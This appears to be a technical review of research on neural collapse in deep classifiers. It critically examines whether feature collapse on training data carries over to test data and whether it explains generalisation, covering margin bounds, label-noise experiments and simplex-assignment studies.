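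For a given type of network and dataset, the average length of the feature vectors at the onset of collapse varied by less than 8 per cent between runs. For a five-layer fully connected network on MNIST, it was about 1.05. Depth, width and weight decay affected how soon the features reached this length but hardly changed the length itself, whereas using a different activation function did change it. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 in the middle of training, their length returned to the same value.

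The unconstrained features model makes this unsurprising for the squared loss. The scores have fixed targets of one and zero, so the margins should be 1. In a ten-class simplex, that requires the lengths of the weight vectors and the centred feature vectors to multiply to 0.9, however weak the weight decay is. Doubling all the decay coefficients also leaves the ratio of the two lengths unchanged. Cross-entropy has no such fixed target, and in the calculation above its optimal $r$ rises as weight decay falls, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold in networks that never switch to the squared loss. Rupa presents the threshold as a marker of the collapsed state and does not claim that it triggers collapse or gives early warning of it.

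In Rupa's experiments with Adam, weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ or more also prevented collapse. But Zhu and colleagues observed collapse at exactly that value when they trained ResNet18 with Adam and cross-entropy. The range of weight decay that allows collapse evidently depends on the network and the loss.

### What a model without inputs leaves out

In the unconstrained features model, an example's feature vector does not depend on its image. Shuffling the images among the labels changes neither the objective nor its minimisers, so the model also predicts collapse on random labels. A network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing that could help it classify new images, and the model omits whatever distinguishes that network from one that can classify them.

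When Mixon and colleagues proposed the model, they acknowledged that its feature map, which is defined only on the training set, has "no hope of generalizing to a test set". To apply the map to a new image, one would first have to extend it, and the theorems do not restrict how. An extension could send every unseen cat to the dog mean instead of the cat mean and still have the same perfect simplex on the training data. Proofs that include the inputs leave the same freedom if their conclusions concern only the features of training examples.

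The same gap affects robustness. Han and colleagues point out that larger singular values of the signal-to-noise matrix protect a linear classifier against adversarial noise of bounded length, but this noise acts on the features, whereas an attacker changes pixels. How far a small change in the pixels moves the features depends on the earlier layers, which are not part of the model.

Mixon and colleagues said that if the feature map generalises, so that a new image lands near the mean of its class, then the simplex formed by collapse helps the classifier to generalise too.

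## Does collapse on the training data carry over to test data?

Theorems about free feature vectors cannot settle whether collapse carries over to test data, but researchers can measure whether new images land near the mean of their class. Up to early 2022, most experiments on neural collapse had used only training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran, focuses on test images. They concluded that neural collapse is primarily an optimisation phenomenon and that its link to generalisation is still unclear. They studied only NC1, the gathering of each class's features at a point, because the other three properties mean little without it.

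### Three kinds of collapse

Let $S$ be a random sample of $n$ labelled images from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and let $h_S^t(x)$ be the feature vector of input $x$ after $t$ steps of training on $S$. Hui and colleagues define three kinds of collapse, all in the limit $t \to \infty$ with $n$ fixed.

Train collapse means that there are distinct points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ such that each training example ends up at the point of its own class:

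$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x_i)=\mu_{y_i}\quad\text{for every }(x_i,y_i)\in S .$$

Weak test collapse means that new inputs also end up at one of $C$ points, though perhaps at the point of a wrong class:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)\in\{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C\}\quad\text{with probability 1 over }x\sim\mathcal D .$$

Strong test collapse means that each new input ends up at the point of its most probable class:

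$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)=\mu_{y^*(x)},\qquad y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\,p_{\mathcal D}(y\mid x).$$

A classifier that always picks $y^*(x)$ is Bayes-optimal, meaning no classifier has a lower expected error. Both kinds of test collapse must hold for every sample size $n$, with probability 1 over the choice of training set.

Strong test collapse is too strict a condition. If a network were trained on $n=10$ random images from CIFAR10, for example, strong test collapse would require it to map all new ships to one point and all new trucks to another, so that anyone who knew which point belonged to which class could read the best possible label off the features. But ten random images include all ten classes only about once in 2,750 draws. In nearly every case, the network would have to separate classes it had never seen, which no training procedure can learn from the data.

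Ordinary networks fall short of strong test collapse even if it only has to hold for the full training set of 50,000 images, rather than at every sample size. If the training images and new images of a class all had the same features, a network with no training errors would also be Bayes-optimal, meaning it would classify new images as well as possible. A ResNet18 that Zhu and colleagues trained without data augmentation got 78.42 per cent of CIFAR10 test images right, while their ResNet50 with augmentation got about 95 per cent. The ResNet18 was therefore far from Bayes-optimal, so its features cannot have been close to strong test collapse.

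Hui and colleagues consider the weak form unlikely too, though it is harder to dismiss than the strong form. Natural images vary by degrees in brightness, position and shape, and weak test collapse requires the network to map this continuum to a few isolated points. After any finite number of training steps, a standard network is a continuous function of its input. If a picture of a cat can be turned gradually into a picture of a dog through pictures that the distribution could also produce, the features must move continuously from one point to the other, and some of the pictures land in between. Endless training might shrink this in-between region to nothing, so the argument does not rule out weak test collapse. The argument also fails if there is a clear gap between the classes, because a continuous function can be constant on each side of a gap.

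Weak test collapse would be poor evidence of accuracy in any case, because any trained network can be modified to satisfy it. Hui and colleagues describe adding layers that replace the network's features with a one-hot code for its predicted class. The modified network makes the same predictions as the original and satisfies weak test collapse perfectly, whether its accuracy is 95 per cent or no better than chance.

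### Measurements on test images

No one can train for infinitely many steps, so Hui and colleagues measured the degree of collapse with a ratio,

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Ave}_c\,\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2}.$$

The centres $\mu_c$ are the class means of the training images for train collapse and of the test images for strong test collapse. For weak test collapse, the researchers found the centres with k-means, which clusters vectors without using their labels, and measured the distance from each feature vector to its nearest centre. They present the ratio as the measure of Papyan and colleagues, but it includes spread in every direction, like the CDNV and unlike the trace ratio.

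The strong test ratio partly measures test error. Suppose weak test collapse is perfect, so the features of every test image sit exactly on a corner of the simplex, but a share $e$ of each class is spread evenly among the wrong corners. The mean of each class's test features then shrinks towards the centre by a factor $a=1-\tfrac{C}{C-1}e$, and the strong ratio is $(1-a^2)/a^2$. For ten classes, this is 0.12 at an error of 5 per cent and 0.73 at the 21.58 per cent error of the ResNet18 above. The strong ratio can therefore be high even when the clusters are tight, because some images are in the wrong clusters. The weak ratio would be zero in both examples, so it is the better measure of whether test features gather at points.

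Hui and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10 without data augmentation. On each dataset they used a ResNet18 (ResNet50 for STL10), a DenseNet201 and a VGG11 with batch normalisation. They trained for 80,000 steps of SGD with batches of 128 images, or about 205 epochs on CIFAR10. Training error reached zero and training loss came close to zero.

The training ratio fell towards zero in many of these settings, but the test ratio levelled off well above it in all of them and never became negligible. For the ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the weak test ratio was lower than the strong one but also did not approach zero. Misclassified images therefore cannot account for the whole gap, and the test features were themselves more diffuse than the training features.

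Collapse on the training data was less universal than the 2020 results suggest. On CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10, the training ratio did not always come close to zero, and VGG networks were among the exceptions. In preliminary runs, random noise such as dropout often sped up collapse, which fits the noise argument of Papyan and colleagues.

There is no agreed threshold for how low a ratio must be to count as collapse. Kothapalli notes that the test ratios of the ResNet18 on CIFAR10 are about as low as the values for a ResNet152 on its own ImageNet training images, which researchers had accepted as collapse. The comparison is rough if the ImageNet figure uses the trace ratio, but the difference between the measures would, if anything, make the CIFAR10 figure look worse. Kothapalli also notes that in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the CDNV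 on test images was roughly ten times that on training images. That gap could count as a failure to collapse if one compares the two values, or as collapse if one only requires both to be small. "Test collapse does not occur" is therefore a claim about degree, and the safer finding is that features collapse much less on test images than on training images.

Hui and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 CIFAR10 images, stopping each run when the training loss reached $10^{-6}$. With more training images, the test ratio fell and the training ratio rose, so the networks that had collapsed most on their training images had collapsed least on test images. VGG11 networks trained on subsets of FashionMNIST showed the same pattern.

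This does not show that train collapse is harmful. More data helps a network learn each class better, which tightens the test clusters, but it also leaves more examples to compress before the training features settle. Dataset size can therefore drive both trends without either affecting the other. Hui and colleagues also note that they measured collapse at a finite time, and that after endless training they would expect the training ratio to be zero at every dataset size. The rise in the training ratio would then reflect only how far each network had got when training stopped. They also warn against reading the fall in the test ratio as evidence that test collapse improves accuracy, since a network with fewer test errors will almost inevitably have tighter test clusters.

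### Collapse without good test accuracy

Collapse on the training data is not sufficient for generalisation. Zhu and colleagues provided a counterexample by training ResNet18 networks and four-layer fully connected networks of various widths on CIFAR10 with all the training labels replaced by random ones. The wide networks memorised the labels, reaching zero training error, and collapsed, as the unconstrained features model predicts. Wider networks collapsed further. The expected test accuracy of a network trained this way is 10 per cent, the same as guessing.

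A defender of the original claim can answer that Papyan and colleagues were writing about ordinary datasets, where there is something to learn and collapse might help a network learn it. Results from random labels cannot refute that version of the claim, but they do show that the geometry of the training features is not by itself evidence of learning.

Training sets with only some wrong labels lie between these extremes. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units to distinguish two classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 or SVHN. Before training, they randomly redrew the labels of between 2.5 and 40 per cent of the training examples. With two classes, half of the redrawn labels are correct by chance on average, so at the highest setting about a fifth of all labels were wrong. They repeated every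 run with ten random seeds.

They then compared memorisation with dilation. Memorisation is the total distance between the features of the relabelled training examples and the mean features of test examples from their true classes. It is large when the network has moved the relabelled examples far from others of their true class to fit the wrong labels. Dilation is NC1 measured on the test set. For cross-entropy, the square root of dilation grew roughly in proportion to memorisation on all four datasets, as long as memorisation was not too large.

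Nguyen and colleagues explain the link through memorisation. Images of the same true class look alike, so a network tends to give them similar features. A cat mislabelled as a dog still looks like a cat, and the network can move it to the dog cluster only by memorising details peculiar to that image. This also distorts the features of unseen cats that resemble it, which spreads out the test cluster. Nguyen and colleagues note that a network can also memorise correctly labelled images, which pulls stray training features back towards their class mean without tightening the clusters of new images. This would give a low training ratio alongside a high test ratio, as Hui and colleagues found.

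The researchers also tried label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and gives the remainder to the other classes. At the same noise level, it led to less memorisation, less dilation and, with few exceptions, higher test accuracy than plain cross-entropy. Memorisation and dilation were related in the same way under both losses, but differently under the squared loss. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that label smoothing gives tighter test clusters when there is little noise, using a two-class model that assumes dilation is proportional to memorisation. The proof explains why label smoothing leads to less memorisation than cross-entropy, but the assumed link between memorisation and dilation is based on the experiments.

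The noise results make test collapse a plausible indicator of how well a network has generalised. They don't support using train collapse in this way, because a network can fit wrong labels and cluster its training features by those labels while its test clusters spread out. The link between test collapse and generalisation is also partly built into the measure, since misclassified test images raise NC1 on the test set in the same way as they raise the strong ratio.

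Even when the labels are correct, collapsed networks can differ in how well they generalise. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, using the same data and nominal weight decay for 200 epochs. All the networks collapsed, but they had "notably different generalization performances". The researchers concluded that collapse "cannot fully explain network generalization" and looked for the explanation in the earlier layers, which each optimiser affects differently.

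This comparison answers the objection about meaningless labels, but it has its own weakness. The collapse measurements were all approaching zero but may not have been equal when training stopped. Someone who thinks collapse explains generalisation could therefore suggest that the less accurate networks had collapsed less, although SGD and Adam ended with similar collapse measurements in the FashionMNIST runs of Zhao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also used PyTorch's default L-BFGS and acknowledged that other versions might generalise better. The comparison shows that networks can approximately collapse and still differ in test accuracy, but leaves open whether the remaining differences in collapse affect accuracy.

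### Good test accuracy without collapse

Collapse on the training data is not necessary for good test accuracy. Suppose we append the pixels of each image to its feature vector and give them zero weight in the classifier. The predictions stay the same, but the features of a class now vary as much as its images do.

Hui and colleagues give a more natural example, training for less than one epoch. The network never sees the same image twice, so it has little chance to fit its training images any better than new ones, and training stops long before the terminal phase. They cite a 2020 study by Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi in which networks trained only on new images matched networks that went over a fixed training set until they fitted it. The example also matters in practice, because developers often train large models on internet data for less than one epoch.

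Hui and colleagues present this as an argument and report no collapse measurements for such networks. The networks in the comparison also differ in how much data they see. At 80,000 steps with batches of 128, a network that never repeats an image needs 10.2 million different ones, about 205 times the CIFAR10 training set. Fresh images may provide a benefit that a network with a small dataset could get only from the late stage of training, when collapse occurs. The example refutes the claim that good accuracy always requires collapse, but experiments that deliberately suppress collapse are needed to test whether accuracy depends on it for a fixed dataset of ordinary size.

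### Is test collapse only slower?

Han, Papyan and Donoho read the test measurements differently. They told AIhub in an interview that they do observe collapse on test data, "but at a much slower rate". If so, Hui and colleagues might have measured their high test ratios before collapse on the test data was complete.

The 80,000-step experiments do not rule out further collapse on test data with longer training. Hui and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which normally brings it close to zero by the last step. Every measurement flattens out when the steps become tiny, so a plateau at the end of a run may only reflect the learning-rate schedule. Slow progress would also be hard to see. In the equations that Han and colleagues derived for training features, the signal-to-noise ratio grows like the fourth root of time, so the ratio of within-class to between-class variance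 falls like one over the square root of time. If test features followed the same law, reducing their variance ratio to a tenth of its value at 80,000 steps would take 100 times as many steps, or 8 million. The equations do not model input images and so do not cover test data, which means this calculation only illustrates how slow collapse could be.

If test variance did keep falling towards zero, collapse could still be a property of the function a network has learned, and not just of the examples it was trained on. The conclusion that test collapse does not occur would then apply only to training runs of practical length.

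Slow collapse on the test data would not show that collapse improves accuracy. A test image on the wrong side of a decision boundary can move closer to the wrong class mean and stay misclassified, so weak test collapse can occur without any change in test error. Strong test collapse would require nearly all the errors to disappear on a dataset such as CIFAR10, but in the 2020 experiments the median gain in accuracy over the terminal phase was 0.35 percentage points. Slow test collapse might even be a drawback for other uses of the features, since Hui and colleagues found that networks with stronger train collapse did worse when retrained to tell finer classes apart.

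Under some conditions, collapse and good test performance provably occur together. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analysed a three-layer network that receives actual inputs, using an approximation for very wide layers. They proved that the training features approximately satisfy NC1 when the training loss and its gradient are both small. They also proved that gradient descent on the squared loss reaches such states in the limit of infinitely small steps. If the classes are well separated in the input distribution, the test loss vanishes as well. With the squared loss, this means that the scores of new images approach their one-hot targets, so on such data the scores themselves collapse in the strong sense.

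The separation between the classes probably makes this possible. It removes the in-between images that prevent weak test collapse, and it makes the classes easy to learn. Wu and Mondelli accordingly claim only that collapse and small test error occur together, not that one causes the other.

Supporters of a link to generalisation can also appeal to larger samples. Hui and colleagues exclude the case of unlimited data by definition, because a network would then have nothing left to generalise to. They therefore do not count the results of Galanti and colleagues as test collapse. But Hui and colleagues' own test ratios fell as the training set grew, so their objections do not rule out the weaker claim that, with enough examples per class, small variance on the training set implies small variance on new data.

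## What do generalisation bounds based on collapse prove?

If features vary little on new data, the nearest-class-mean rule makes few errors, and the proof is short. Take a class $c$ and let $\mu_c$ be its population mean: the average feature vector over every image of the class that the data source could produce, whether or not it is in the training set. Let $V=\mathbb E\lVert h(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2$ be the population variance of the class, and let $D$ be the distance from $\mu_c$ to the nearest other class mean. The rule misclassifies an image of class $c$ only if its features $h$ are at least as close to some other mean $\mu_j$ as to $\mu_c$. In that case

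$$D\le\lVert\mu_c-\mu_j\rVert\le\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert+\lVert h-\mu_j\rVert\le 2\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert ,$$

so the features lie at least $D/2$ from their own class mean. The share of images that far out cannot exceed $V/(D/2)^2$, because otherwise they alone would push the average squared distance above $V$. Therefore

$$P(\text{error})\le\frac{4V}{D^2}.$$

If $V/D^2$ is 0.01, the rule errs on at most 4 per cent of the class, but at 0.25 the limit is 100 per cent and the bound is uninformative. For two classes with equal variance, $V/D^2$ is the CDNV, and Galanti and colleagues use a similar inequality for classes absent from training.

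The inequality is usually very loose because it must hold for every distribution with variance $V$, including ones where all the spread comes from a few images near the boundary. If the features instead follow a normal distribution along the line to a single neighbouring mean, then at $V/D^2=0.01$ the boundary is five standard deviations away and the error rate is about 3 in 10 million. At $V/D^2=0.25$, the boundary is one standard deviation away and the error rate is 16 per cent.

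The simplex affects this inequality only through $D$. For class means of length $R$, $D^2$ is $2R^2$ if they are at right angles and $2R^2\,C/(C-1)$ if they form a simplex. The simplex therefore lowers the limit on the error by a tenth with ten classes and by a thousandth with 1,000. Halving the variance would halve the limit.

The main difficulty is that $V$ and $D$ are population quantities, while training shrinks only the variance ratio on the training sample. This sample ratio would be a fair estimate of the population ratio if the feature map were fixed before the examples were drawn. But training chooses the feature map to fit those examples, so the estimate is too low. The networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on random labels are an extreme case. Their sample ratio approached zero, but random labels are unrelated to the images, so every class has the same population mean and $D$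 is zero.

Counting the errors on held-out images is simpler and more accurate than estimating $V$ and $D$ from them. A useful bound has to start from the training set and limit how far the population can differ from it.

### Bounds based on the margin

In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why test accuracy rises after training error has reached zero. They argue that the margin keeps growing in the terminal phase, and that a larger margin lowers the upper bound on test error.

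Let the margin $p_{\min}$ be the smallest amount by which the correct class outscores any other class on the training set. The cross-entropy summed over the training set is at least $\log(1+e^{-p_{\min}})$. If the sum is below 0.01, the margin is therefore at least 4.6, and as the sum falls to zero, the margin grows without limit. Gao and colleagues observed this growth in VGG11, ResNet32 and DenseNet121 networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100.

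They liken the last layer to a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the largest possible margin. But a support vector machine maximises the margin for weights of a fixed length, and their version doesn't limit the length. Doubling the last-layer weights therefore doubles the margin $p_{\min}$ without changing any prediction, so growth in $p_{\min}$ alone is not a reason to expect better test accuracy.

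Their bound on test error uses the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$, which measures how well a set of functions $\mathcal F$ can fit noise. To compute it, give $n$ examples random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, find the function in $\mathcal F$ whose outputs agree best with them, and average that agreement over the random labels. Here $\mathcal F$ contains all the differences between two class scores that the permitted networks can produce, and $K$ is the largest such difference on any input. Suppose that each of the $C$ classes has $n$ training examples and that class $c$ outscores class $j$ by more than $\gamma_{cj}$ on all of its own. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error is at most

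$$\frac1C\sum_{c}\sum_{j\ne c}\left[\frac{\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)}{\gamma_{cj}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\log_2(4K/\gamma_{cj})}{n}}\right]+(C-1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(C(C-1)/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Larger margins lower this expression if $\mathcal F$ and $K$ stay the same. But the margins can never exceed $K$, so this theorem is incompatible with the one about unlimited growth. Raising $K$ to allow larger weights also raises the complexity. Doubling every margin by doubling the permitted weights leaves the expression unchanged. To explain the gain in accuracy, Gao and colleagues would need to show that the margin grows relative to the size of the weights. The theorem by Soudry and others makes this plausible for fixed features, but neither the new theorem nor the plots of $p_{\min}$ establish it for whole networks.

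The bound is also too loose to be informative on their own datasets. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images per class. Even if every margin equals $K$ and the complexity is zero, the remaining terms give an error of 35 per cent at $\delta=0.05$. CIFAR100 has 500 images per class and 99 rival classes for each, so the term containing $K$ is by itself 3.7, an error of 370 per cent. If the permitted networks can fit random labels with margin $\gamma$, then $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ is at least $\gamma$, and the complexity term alone is at least $C-1$. The bound could help only for a set of networks too restricted to memorise labels this way.

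This bound depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary, however the others are spread, so variability collapse plays no direct part in it. The simplex tightens the bound slightly. Its margins are equal, which minimises the sum of $1/\gamma_{cj}$ for a given average margin, and with ten classes they are 11 per cent larger than those of orthogonal vectors of the same lengths.

Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, address the problem of scale directly. They study ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the network's output by the same constant. They therefore write the network as $\rho f_V(x)$, where $\rho$ is the product of the layers' weight norms and $f_V$ is the same network with each layer's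 weights scaled to norm 1.

With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a network with zero squared loss satisfies $\rho f_V(x_i)=y_i$ on every training example, so its normalised margin $y_i f_V(x_i)$ is exactly $1/\rho$. Zero loss and perfectly collapsed outputs do not determine $\rho$. Two networks can both fit the training labels exactly while one has $\rho=10$ and the other $\rho=1{,}000$, a hundredfold difference in normalised margin.

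Weight decay penalises large $\rho$. If all the examples have normalised margin $\mu$ and the penalty is $\lambda\rho^2$, the loss is stationary at $\rho=\mu/(\mu^2+\lambda)$. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, this gives $\rho\approx9.1$ and outputs of about 0.91 instead of 1. Xu and colleagues derive bounds on test error in which $\rho$ is the main quantity. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across an image, and they count the filter's norm once instead of once for every position. This makes their bounds orders of magnitude smaller than the classical ones for dense networks.

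Xu and colleagues tested the approach on two CIFAR10 classes with 10,000 training images. They acknowledge that the bounds are still vacuous at normal training set sizes, though much closer to the test error than earlier estimates. They also cite empirical work that found little evidence that norms and margins correlate well with generalisation.

The same paper proves, without treating the features as free variables, that training leads to a simplex. It describes the proof as free of any assumption, but the set-up includes weight normalisation, weight decay and convergence to a global minimum. The error bound depends on $\rho$ and does not assume collapse. In this account, weight decay encourages both small $\rho$ and collapse, so the two could appear together even if collapse did nothing for test accuracy. With two classes, the simplex could hardly contribute, because centring makes any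 two distinct class means opposite and equally long.

### Bounds that include the inputs

A margin bound applies to whatever data the network receives, so it cannot explain why the same network collapses on both real and random labels but generalises only on the real ones, unless the two cases happen to differ in margin. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) takes the data into account. For shallow networks, it gives conditions for collapse that involve the signal-to-noise ratio of the inputs, which compares the distance between the classes with the random variation within them.

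Hong and Ling find that a network can collapse and still generalise badly when the signal-to-noise ratio is too low. Wu and Mondelli point out that Hong and Ling also penalise the size of the features, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the weights.

A simpler linear example shows how collapse can be so uninformative. Inputs have 10,000 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the two classes are centred at $+m$ and $-m$. There are 100 training examples. Because there are far more coordinates than examples, some linear map sends every training input exactly to its label of $+1$ or $-1$, even if $m$ is zero. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started at zero, finds the smallest such map, and that map's single output serves as the feature.

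The training features collapse perfectly whatever the length of $m$, but the error on new inputs is about 1.3 per cent if $m$ has length 5 and about 46 per cent if it has length 1. The sample ratio is zero in both problems, while the population ratio $V/D^2$ is about 0.05 in the easier one and about 25 in the harder one. The basic inequality therefore guarantees an error of at most 20 per cent in the easier problem and gives no information in the harder one. The two problems have identical training geometry, so no function of that geometry could distinguish them.

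Wu and Mondelli's theorems about a wide three-layer network are more encouraging. Their proof that the training features collapse has a simple core. When the squared loss is small, the classifier's scores for each training example are close to its one-hot label. The part of the features that affects the scores has then already collapsed, but there could still be spread in directions that the classifier ignores. The gradient of the loss moves features only along the class weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks whatever lies in other directions. At a point where the overall gradient nearly vanishes, little spread can therefore remain. With the class weight vectors as the rows of $W$ and $y_i$ as the one-hot label, the features are approximately

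$$h_i\approx W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}y_i ,$$

up to a constant factor. Examples with the same label have the same right-hand side, which is NC1. The formula does not require the weight vectors to have equal lengths or angles, so the class means need not form a simplex. In one of their experiments, on MNIST digits regrouped into three classes, Wu and Mondelli even kept the last layer fixed at its random starting value, and the features still collapsed.

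The proof that test error is also low requires the data to be linearly separable with a margin. For every class $k$, there must be a vector $u_k$ of bounded length such that $u_k^\top x\ge\tau$ for all possible inputs of that class and $u_k^\top x<-\tau$ for all possible inputs of the other classes. Photographs in pixel form are unlikely to satisfy this condition, since one weighted sum of pixel values would have to separate all cats from everything else. The theorem also requires a particular training procedure, which finds the best possible first layers for a fixed classifier, then trains all layers together by gradient descent with infinitely small steps and added noise.

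Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error for $C$ classes and a total of $N$ training examples is at most

$$a\,\log\!\left(\frac{bN}{\delta_0}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{2N}}+6C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{N}} ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $N$ and $\delta_0$ is the degree of collapse one wants to guarantee. After enough training, the within-class share of the total feature variance falls to $\delta_0$ or less.

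The timing in this theorem matters for the dispute about cause and effect. The error bound holds throughout the second training stage, but collapse is guaranteed only after a sufficiently long time. The bound therefore covers networks that have not collapsed, and it does not improve when collapse occurs. It follows from a limit on the network's complexity and the fact that a small network can fit separable data. Requiring tighter collapse makes the bound slightly worse, because $\delta_0$ appears in the denominator inside the logarithm.

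The guarantee is meaningful only for very large samples. With ten classes and $\delta=0.05$, the part of the bound without unknown constants is 52 per cent for 50,000 examples and falls to 5 per cent only at about 5.3 million. The theorem also needs extremely weak noise and penalties. Their strength is $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the sixth power of a quantity that includes $640N/\delta_0$. If all the other constants were 1, then 1,000 examples and $\delta_0=0.1$ would give a $\beta$ of about $7\times10^{40}$. Wu and Mondelli's experiments used ordinary strengths such as $10^{-4}$ and tracked training loss, gradient and collapse, but not test error.

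### Does it matter which class gets which vertex?

Ten classes can be assigned to the ten vertices of a simplex in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same lengths, angles and training loss. If test accuracy depended on the assignment, the measures NC1 to NC4 would omit an important part of the training geometry.

Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the classifier before training. They made ten copies of a simplex with the classes shuffled among the vertices and ten with the whole simplex rotated, then trained a network with each copy as its frozen last layer. All the runs used the same random seed, so they shared the order of the training images, the augmentation and the starting weights. The networks were trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with 32 and 256 feature dimensions respectively, which is enough to fit a simplex. Test accuracy varied within each group of ten, although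 training accuracy was 100 per cent and training loss was close to zero. They concluded that both the assignment of classes to vertices and the orientation of the simplex affect generalisation.

They also offer a theorem to explain why assignment might matter. If a new image is close enough to the nearest training image of its class, their features are close too, and the network classifies the new image correctly. For a fully collapsed network with equally long features and weights, "close enough" means within $D/(2L)$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two images. This is the $D/2$ from the basic inequality, divided by $L$ to convert a distance in feature space into one in pixel space.

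The theorem then counts the balls of that radius needed to cover all possible images of a class. If the class has at least that many training examples, the chance that a new image has no close neighbour among them is at most the number of balls divided by twice the number of examples. Two images in the same ball can be two radii apart, so the proof strictly needs balls of half the radius, and more of them. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which images can vary. A class that extends over ten radii in each of 20 directions needs more than $10^{20}$ balls, but CIFAR10 has only 5,000 training images per class. Gao and colleagues accept that the theorem applies only to low-dimensional data.

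In an exact simplex, $D$ is the same for every pair of classes, so this bound is the same for every assignment. Gao and colleagues recognise this, and their explanation relies on margins differing between pairs in real networks. They found large differences in their own CIFAR10 networks. The theorem therefore connects the effect of assignment to departures from the simplex. Gao and colleagues had inferred from training accuracy and loss that their networks shared the simplex geometry, but the differences in margins show that the networks had not fully reached it.

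A further theorem is meant to remove the need for so many examples, but it guarantees nothing. Its proof works only if the margin, divided by the distance between the two weight vectors, exceeds $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples per class. The features are at least as long as this scaled margin, so their length must also exceed $\sqrt n$. For features that long, the theorem's upper bound on the error is always above 100 per cent.

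Every run effectively had a different random start, which explains the experiments more simply than assignment does. The vertices of a simplex are all equally far apart, so shuffling the classes among them is the same as rotating or reflecting the simplex. Gao and colleagues also added a trainable linear layer to set the number of feature dimensions. Its output is $A\,g(x)$, where $g(x)$ comes from the rest of the network. Rotating the frozen classifier $W$ by a matrix $R$ changes the scores from $WA\,g(x)$ to $WR^\top\!A\,g(x)$. The original classifier gives exactly these scores if the layer starts at $R^\top\!A$ instead of $A$.

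This equivalence holds at every step of SGD with momentum and weight decay, as long as no nonlinearity follows the added layer. Training with a rotated classifier is therefore the same as training with the original classifier from a rotated start. Since the starting weights are random, a rotated start is in effect another random draw. Using the same seed does not remove this variation, because the rotation changes the start relative to the classifier.

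*A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test because it uses too few feature dimensions for a simplex. With six dimensions for ten classes and 64 for 100, some classes must be closer together than others. Four classes in a plane, for example, form a cross, in which each class has two neighbours at 90 degrees and one class opposite. Dogs could then be next to cats or opposite them, and no rotation turns one arrangement into the other. The researchers expected that separating similar classes would hurt generalisation.

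They again trained ten networks with shuffled classes and ten with rotated classifiers for each combination of dataset and network. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy over the ten runs, followed by the difference between the best and worst run, both in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Classes shuffled | Classifier rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | VGG11 | 0.21 / 0.71 | 0.32 / 1.07 |
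| CIFAR10 | ResNet34 | 0.20 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 1.73 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | 0.16 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.63 |
| CIFAR100 | VGG11 | 0.35 / 1.38 | 0.46 / 1.52 |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet34 | 0.47 / 1.37 | 0.40 / 1.16 |
| CIFAR100 | DenseNet121 | 0.23 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 1.59 |

In five of the six rows, shuffling the classes made less difference than rotating the classifier. Gao and colleagues found the effect of rotation surprising and did not explain it. If rotation is just a new random start, the rotation column measures ordinary variation between runs, and shuffling produced no more variation than that. These experiments therefore give no good evidence that assignment matters, even where it could. The paper also lists ten individual VGG11 runs as shuffled, but their test losses differ by up to 0.14, which matches the paper's summary figure for rotation rather than the 0.034 it gives for shuffling. The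 label is probably wrong.

A convincing test would place similar classes next to each other in some networks and far apart in others, and repeat each arrangement with many seeds. In the table, networks that fit their training data equally well differed in test accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.54 points. The median gain that Papyan and colleagues reported for the terminal phase, 0.35 points, falls within that range, but they compared two epochs of the same run, which cancels some of this variation.

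## Do networks that collapse more generalise better?

One way to test for a link is to train many networks, measure how far each has collapsed, and check whether the more collapsed ones do better on new data. But greater size, longer training and stronger weight decay can each increase both collapse and accuracy, so the two may rise together without either affecting the other. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) made this comparison with 230 small language models and then tried to remove the effects of size and training time.

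### Language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, called the context. It is therefore a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Wu and Papyan trained their models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This setup breaks every condition under which researchers normally expect collapse.

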